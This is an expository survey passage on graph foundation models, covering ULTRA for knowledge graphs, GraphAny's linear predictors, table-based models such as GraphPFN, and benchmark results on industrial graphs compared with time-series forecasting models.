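### The search for a graph vocabulary

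*Graph Foundation Models are Already Here* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) argues that knowledge can transfer between graphs only if they share a "graph vocabulary", meaning basic units that mean the same thing in every graph. Language models have a shared vocabulary because they break all text into units from the same set of words and word fragments. A graph vocabulary can be a list of units or a network that gives matching structures in different graphs the same representation.

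A good vocabulary must distinguish different structures. Suppose Ann, Ben, Cara and Dan stand in a row, and each is friends only with the people next to them. Ann and Dan have identical surroundings, because each has one friend, who has one other friend. Without other features, an ordinary GNN gives Ann and Dan the same representation, so it assigns the same probability to a link from Ben to Ann as to one from Ben to Dan, even though Ann is next to Ben and Dan is two steps away. Developers can solve this by marking Ben before the network runs, so that every other node's representation depends on its position relative to him.

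The vocabulary must also cover structures missing from the model's training data. Mao and colleagues look for candidates in network science, such as homophily and the tendency of friends of friends to become friends. These patterns hold in many domains but not all. Mao and colleagues also cite research showing that a single GNN can do well on homophilous patterns or on their opposite, but not on both.

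*GFT* (Wang, 2024) proposed a vocabulary of computation trees. A node's tree consists of its neighbours, their neighbours and so on, which is the information a GNN combines. Later results were uneven even on citation networks. *Evaluating Progress in Graph Foundation Models* (Yu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested GFT on graphs it had not trained on, giving it one labelled example per class. GFT classified 53.6% of papers correctly on PubMed, compared with 48.6% for an ordinary GNN without pretraining. On the much larger ogbn-mag network, its accuracy was 1.5%, compared with 5.8% for the ordinary GNN.

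Some developers don't aim to cover all graphs. In *Towards Graph Foundation Models*, Wang, Wang and Fan (2025) distinguish domain-specific models, such as TxGNN for medicine and GridFM for power grids, from general-purpose ones, which they consider not yet ready for direct use in practice. They class ULTRA, a model for knowledge graphs, as domain-specific, but Mao and colleagues call it task-specific and point out that it works on data from various domains. Mao and colleagues' label fits better because knowledge graphs are a narrower data type rather than a domain. They store facts as links with named relations, and the facts can be about films, medicine or geography.

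### ULTRA and how relations meet

*Towards Foundation Models for Knowledge Graph Reasoning* (Galkin, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) presents ULTRA, a model that completes facts such as "ibuprofen treats ...". Every fact has a head (ibuprofen), a relation (treats) and a tail (the missing answer). Different knowledge graphs often have no entities or relations in common, so ULTRA ignores their names and uses only which relations share entities, and whether those entities are heads or tails in each relation.

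Suppose one graph contains the facts that Ann directed a film, that the film belongs to the comedy genre, and that Ann is known for comedy. Another contains the facts that aspirin targets a protein, that the protein contributes to inflammation, and that aspirin treats inflammation. The three relations connect to one another in the same way in both graphs.

| How two relations meet | Films | Medicine |
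|---|---|---|
| Tail of one is head of the other | "directed" and "belongs to" meet at the film | "targets" and "contributes to" meet at the protein |
| Same head | "known for" and "directed" meet at Ann | "treats" and "targets" meet at aspirin |
| Same tail | "known for" and "belongs to" meet at comedy | "treats" and "contributes to" meet at inflammation |

ULTRA also records the first kind of meeting in reverse, from head to tail, which makes four kinds. To complete "ibuprofen treats ...", it works in three steps:

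1. It builds a second graph whose nodes are the relations and whose links are the four kinds of meeting.
2. It marks "treats" with a list of ones and every other relation with zeros, then runs a GNN on this second graph. Each relation gets a list of numbers that describes its position relative to "treats".
3. It returns to the original graph, marks ibuprofen, and runs another GNN that uses these lists to process the links. The network then scores every entity as a possible answer.

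If ULTRA has learned from films that directing a comedy is evidence of being known for comedy, it can apply the same pattern to ibuprofen. Ibuprofen targets a protein that contributes to inflammation, so ULTRA gives inflammation a high score.

ULTRA has no access to what the names of relations mean, so it may struggle to distinguish relations with opposite meanings if they connect to other relations in the same ways. If "treats" and "has the side effect" both link drugs to conditions, the path through the protein may count equally as evidence for both. ULTRA can still use other links, such as those of similar drugs.

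Galkin and colleagues pretrained ULTRA, a model with only 177,000 parameters, on three knowledge graphs. They scored it by mean reciprocal rank, which averages 1 for a correct answer ranked first, 1/2 for one ranked second, and so on. Across 40 other graphs, ULTRA scored 0.395 without further training, compared with 0.344 for the best published models trained on each graph. Fine-tuning raised ULTRA's score to 0.422. But on 13 of the 40 graphs, most of them larger than the rest, ULTRA did worse than the models trained on each graph until it was fine-tuned (0.312 against 0.348).

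Part of this lead comes from the model's design rather than pretraining. When Galkin and colleagues trained a separate copy of ULTRA from scratch on each of 54 graphs, the copies averaged 0.393. The single pretrained model averaged 0.366 without fine-tuning and 0.408 with it. Pretraining on more than three graphs barely improved the results, though the model may have been too small to benefit.

*LLM as Prompter* (2024) still treated ULTRA as the state of the art for entirely new knowledge graphs, and used a language model for graphs with few known facts. A language model could also help with the problem of side effects, because it has learned what "treats" means.

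### GraphAny and fitting a new graph directly

*Fully-inductive Node Classification on Arbitrary Graphs* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) introduces GraphAny, a model built to label nodes in any graph, whatever its features and classes. GraphAny fits simple linear predictors to the labelled nodes of each new graph and learns only how to combine them, rather than trying to match the features of different graphs.

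For example, a review site might know that user A is fraudulent (+1) and user B is honest (−1), and want to classify user C using two predictors. The only feature is how many reviews a user writes per day, relative to the average.

| | Label | User's own value | Average of user's neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | 2 | 1 |
| B | −1 | −2 | −1 |
| C | ? | −1 | 2 |

For each column *f*, the least-squares slope is the sum of *f* × label divided by the sum of *f*², with both sums taken over A and B. The slope is 4/8 = 0.5 for the users' own values and 2/2 = 1 for the neighbours' averages. The first predictor therefore scores C at −0.5 (honest), and the second scores it at 2 (fraudulent). If GraphAny weights them 0.2 and 0.8, the result is 0.2 × (−0.5) + 0.8 × 2 = 1.5, so it classifies C as fraudulent.

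With any number of features and classes, the formula becomes

$$\hat Y=F F_L^{+}Y_L$$

where *F* holds the processed features of all nodes, *F*ₗ those of the labelled nodes, and *Y*ₗ their labels. The plus sign denotes the pseudoinverse, which gives the least-squares solution directly, without repeated training steps. GraphAny uses five versions of *F*: the node's own features, averages over one and two steps, and two versions based on how a node differs from its neighbours, which suit graphs without homophily.

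For each node, a small network sets the weights of the five predictions. Its only inputs are the distances between those predictions, so it can run on any graph. The distances shrink as the number of classes grows, so GraphAny rescales them to make graphs comparable, much as TimesFM-3 rescales series of different sizes. Which predictors agree with one another depends on whether the graph is homophilous, and the network learns this pattern.

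Zhao and colleagues trained GraphAny on 120 labelled nodes from Wisconsin, a small network of web pages. Across 31 graphs, including Wisconsin, it averaged 67.3% accuracy. Two standard GNNs trained separately on each graph averaged 66.6% and 67.0%, and the best single linear predictor averaged 64.4%. Training GraphAny on far larger graphs instead of Wisconsin raised its average by only 0.2 points, so what it transfers between graphs is apparently simple enough to learn from one small graph.

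It did much worse than the GNNs on large graphs. On Arxiv, a network of research papers, it scored 57.8%, while a standard GNN scored 71.7%. A version trained on Arxiv itself still reached only 58.7%, so unfamiliarity with the graph was not the cause. Linear predictors are probably too simple to benefit from so many labelled nodes.

### Tests on industrial graphs

GraphAny's developers tested it mostly on standard academic datasets. Bazhenov and colleagues chose industrial graphs partly because the academic datasets cover few applications, mainly citation networks and online shopping, and rarely include mixed numerical features. They tested the general models OpenGraph, AnyGraph, GCOPE and TS-GNN. Of these, TS-GNN is most like GraphAny because it also solves least-squares problems on each new graph.

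The general models performed badly. In sorting H&M products into 21 categories, the four models scored between 9.5% and 20.1% accuracy, while always choosing the largest category gives 19.5%. LightGBM, a method based on decision trees, reached 39.7% without using the links, and the best GNN trained on the graph reached 69.2%. In finding fraudulent websites, AnyGraph had an average precision of 0.7%, practically the same as a constant prediction, compared with 13.3% for the best GNN. The other three general models could not complete that task.

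Platonov and colleagues repeated the test in June 2026 with nine general models and ten of the tasks. They tuned the competing GNNs with 100 trials for each. Six of the general models lost to these GNNs every time, including SAMGPT and MDGFM, which classified only 14.6% and 9.1% of the H&M products correctly.

The same two models did fairly well in Tong and colleagues' tests, averaging 85.8% and 85.9% accuracy on citation, co-author and shopping networks. The gap between the two studies' results is due to differences in method as well as data. Tong and colleagues froze each pretrained network and trained a new classifier on its output, while Platonov and colleagues used the models' own fine-tuning procedures. Self-supervised methods not designed for transfer between domains also reached 79% to 84% in Tong and colleagues' tests, so high accuracy there is weak evidence of general ability.

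### Graphs as tables

The three general models that did well in Platonov and colleagues' tests, G2T-FM, TAG and GraphPFN, all build on methods for tables. Tables also differ in the number and meaning of their columns. Prior-data fitted networks such as TabPFN handle this by inferring from each table's labelled rows how its columns relate to the labels.

*Turning Tabular Foundation Models into Graph Foundation Models* (2025) describes G2T-FM, which uses a tabular foundation model to make predictions on graphs. It turns each node into a row of a table and adds columns computed from the graph. For a user of a review site, these could include the neighbours' average number of reviews. The tabular model then uses the rows with known labels to predict the labels of the others. *GraphPFN* (2025) presents a model that instead passes information between neighbouring nodes inside the neural network.

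The table below shows Platonov and colleagues' results for five tasks, in percent. "Older general models" are the six that don't use this approach. They could not predict quantities such as speed.

| Task (measure) | Best tuned GNN | Best older general model | GraphPFN | GraphPFN, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H&M product category (accuracy) | 73.5 | 20.1 | 55.3 | 78.7 |
| Banned crowd workers (average precision) | 58.9 | 40.4 | 61.3 | 62.8 |
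| Fraudulent reviewers (average precision) | 78.5 | 66.1 | 80.3 | 80.9 |
| Traffic speed, larger city (R²) | 55.3 | – | 58.5 | 64.1 |
| Views on Twitch (R²) | 78.0 | – | 73.2 | 79.0 |

Without fine-tuning, GraphPFN beat the best GNN on seven of the ten tasks. After fine-tuning, it came first on all ten. One of the researchers, Dmitry Eremeev, also developed GraphPFN and G2T-FM, so this is not an independent test of those models. The baseline was strong, though, because GraphPFN was compared with the best of eight GNNs on each task.

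GraphPFN takes more compute to run than a trained GNN, which labels a whole graph in about two seconds or less. But finding good settings for a GNN took Platonov and colleagues from about an hour to more than a week, depending on the GNN and the dataset. A company that needs predictions for many different graphs could avoid much of that tuning with a general model, while one that needs predictions for the same graph every minute may prefer a GNN.

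These results are evidence that a useful general model can be built for a data type as varied as graphs. They give little support for training on many real domains, because GraphPFN and its relatives share a method that learns from artificial datasets.

### When more graphs don't help

Tong and colleagues tested how adding real graphs from other sources to pretraining affects accuracy. They held out one of six graphs at a time and pretrained on one to five of the others. For four existing methods, going from one source graph to five changed accuracy by no more than 0.63 points. The training budget was fixed, so each added graph left fewer training steps for the others.

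Their method, FLO, gained 1.4 to 6.3 points on each of the six graphs. Tong and colleagues attribute part of the other methods' failure to conflicting adjustments from different graphs. FLO's network therefore takes some of its training targets from a slowly changing average of past parameters. They calculate that with five source graphs, averaging reduces the swings in those parameters to less than 1% of their original size. FLO also trains a companion network that receives the features but not the links, and uses its output to correct the GNN. If the gains hold up elsewhere, much of the harm from mixing graphs is avoidable, as it was when Ding and colleagues mixed waves with financial series. But three of the six graphs are citation networks and two are shopping networks, so training usually included a graph of the same kind as the held-out one.

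Other researchers report that training on source graphs can directly harm performance. In the tests of *MDGMIX* (2026), removing some source graphs occasionally made existing methods more accurate. *ReCoG* (2026) reports that four methods transferred better between domains after the researchers deleted a large share of the links in the source graphs. The researchers attribute this to the GNN mixing neighbours' features differently in each graph, which places conflicting demands on a shared network. Links distinguish a graph from a table, so this result fits well with the success of models based on tables.

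Yu and colleagues' benchmark, with eight general models and 33 datasets, gives more support to broad pretraining. They compared pretraining on three citation networks with pretraining on a wide mix of topics. In five of seven topics, the wide mix was better in at least half of the comparisons. However, the wide mix also contained many more datasets, so the gain may come from quantity rather than variety. *Unified Multi-Domain Graph Pre-training for Homogeneous and Heterogeneous Graphs* (2026) also found that results on two citation networks improved as the pretraining graphs became more diverse. But on one test, a narrower selection gave the best result, and the researchers conclude that similarity to the target matters most.

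Molecules were an exception in Yu and colleagues' tests. On BZR, a set of molecules, six of the eight models did better after pretraining only on citations than after pretraining on the wide mix, even though the mix included other molecules. This is little evidence that pretraining on citations helps a model learn chemistry, because with one labelled example for each of the two classes, none of the models reached 60% accuracy, and random guessing gets 50%.

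### Models for one kind of graph

Molecules should suit a specialised model well. They are all made of the same elements, which gives developers a common set of node features, and the same physics governs every bond. Wang and colleagues credit models such as MiniMol and JMP with better predictions of molecular properties and of the forces between atoms. Yu and colleagues found that general models scored low on molecules, but they did not include specialised molecular models, so their results don't show how much better one would do.

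Some methods designed for one graph format beat the general models they were compared with. HECo, a method for graphs with several types of node and link, classified 81% of nodes correctly on ACM, a citation network, far more than any general model. On two other graphs, a citation network and a financial network, a simpler method beat all eight general models. Both methods had the advantage of pretraining only on the test graph, without its labels, while the general models were pretrained on it along with many others.

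ULTRA is still the best evidence that a foundation model can be built for a narrower data type, in this case knowledge graphs. Yu and colleagues tested their general models on a related task, naming the relation between two entities after seeing one example of each relation. On WN18RR, a graph of relations between words, the best general model was right 16.6% of the time and an ordinary GNN 15.5%. They did not test ULTRA, and its scores are for a different task.

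For social and recommendation graphs, the largest datasets belong to companies. Part of GraphLand comes from the services of a large technology company, and Bazhenov and colleagues write that graph methods have proved useful there. Outsiders can test models on the published data but can't check the claim about internal use. They also can't check other platforms' reports on their own recommendation systems unless those platforms publish the data. Public leaderboards are a poor substitute, since the designs at the top seldom reach deployment, according to *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains*, a survey of twelve fields (Bahi, 2026).

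The public social networks in GraphLand include Pokec, which has 1.6 million users. The task is to predict which of 183 regions a user comes from. With a tenth of the users labelled, the best GNN trained on Pokec was right 46.5% of the time and AnyGraph 24.7%. Always choosing the most common region would be right 3.8% of the time. AnyGraph did far better than that, probably because friends usually live in the same region and a general model can use that.

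Even a model trained on a single social network may not work well on that network's future users. When half the users of the social network Pokec were labelled at random, the best GNN scored 50.1%. The score fell to 25.1% when the labelled users were instead the first to join, and to 17.2% when the later users were also missing from the graph during training. A platform's graph changes as it grows, so training on one domain doesn't guarantee that the same patterns will hold there later.

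### Why time series are the easier case

General forecasting models beat simple baselines years before general graph models did. One reason is that a time series contains examples of what a model has to predict, whereas a graph of user accounts contains no examples of fraud until somebody labels some. A shop's 960 days of sales, for instance, include hundreds of cases of one month's sales following another, and a model can use them to infer how that series behaves. Knowledge graphs are closer to time series in this respect, since the known facts are examples of the facts to be predicted, and ULTRA does well on them without any labels.

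Time series also have more structure in common than graphs do. They are all ordered in time, and forecasters nearly always want the next values. A common format therefore helps much more in forecasting than it does for graphs, and the success of TimesFM-3 is no reason to expect the same from every data type. But GraphPFN succeeded on the same industrial graphs where early graph models had failed, so those failures didn't prove that general graph models can't work.

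For both graphs and time series, the best evidence for general models comes from methods that use artificial data to teach a model how to use the examples it is given. Chronos-2 learned to use covariates this way, and tabular models learned to use labelled rows. Evidence that more varied real data improves a model is weaker for graphs than for time series. ULTRA improved little after its third training graph, and GraphAny needed only one training graph.
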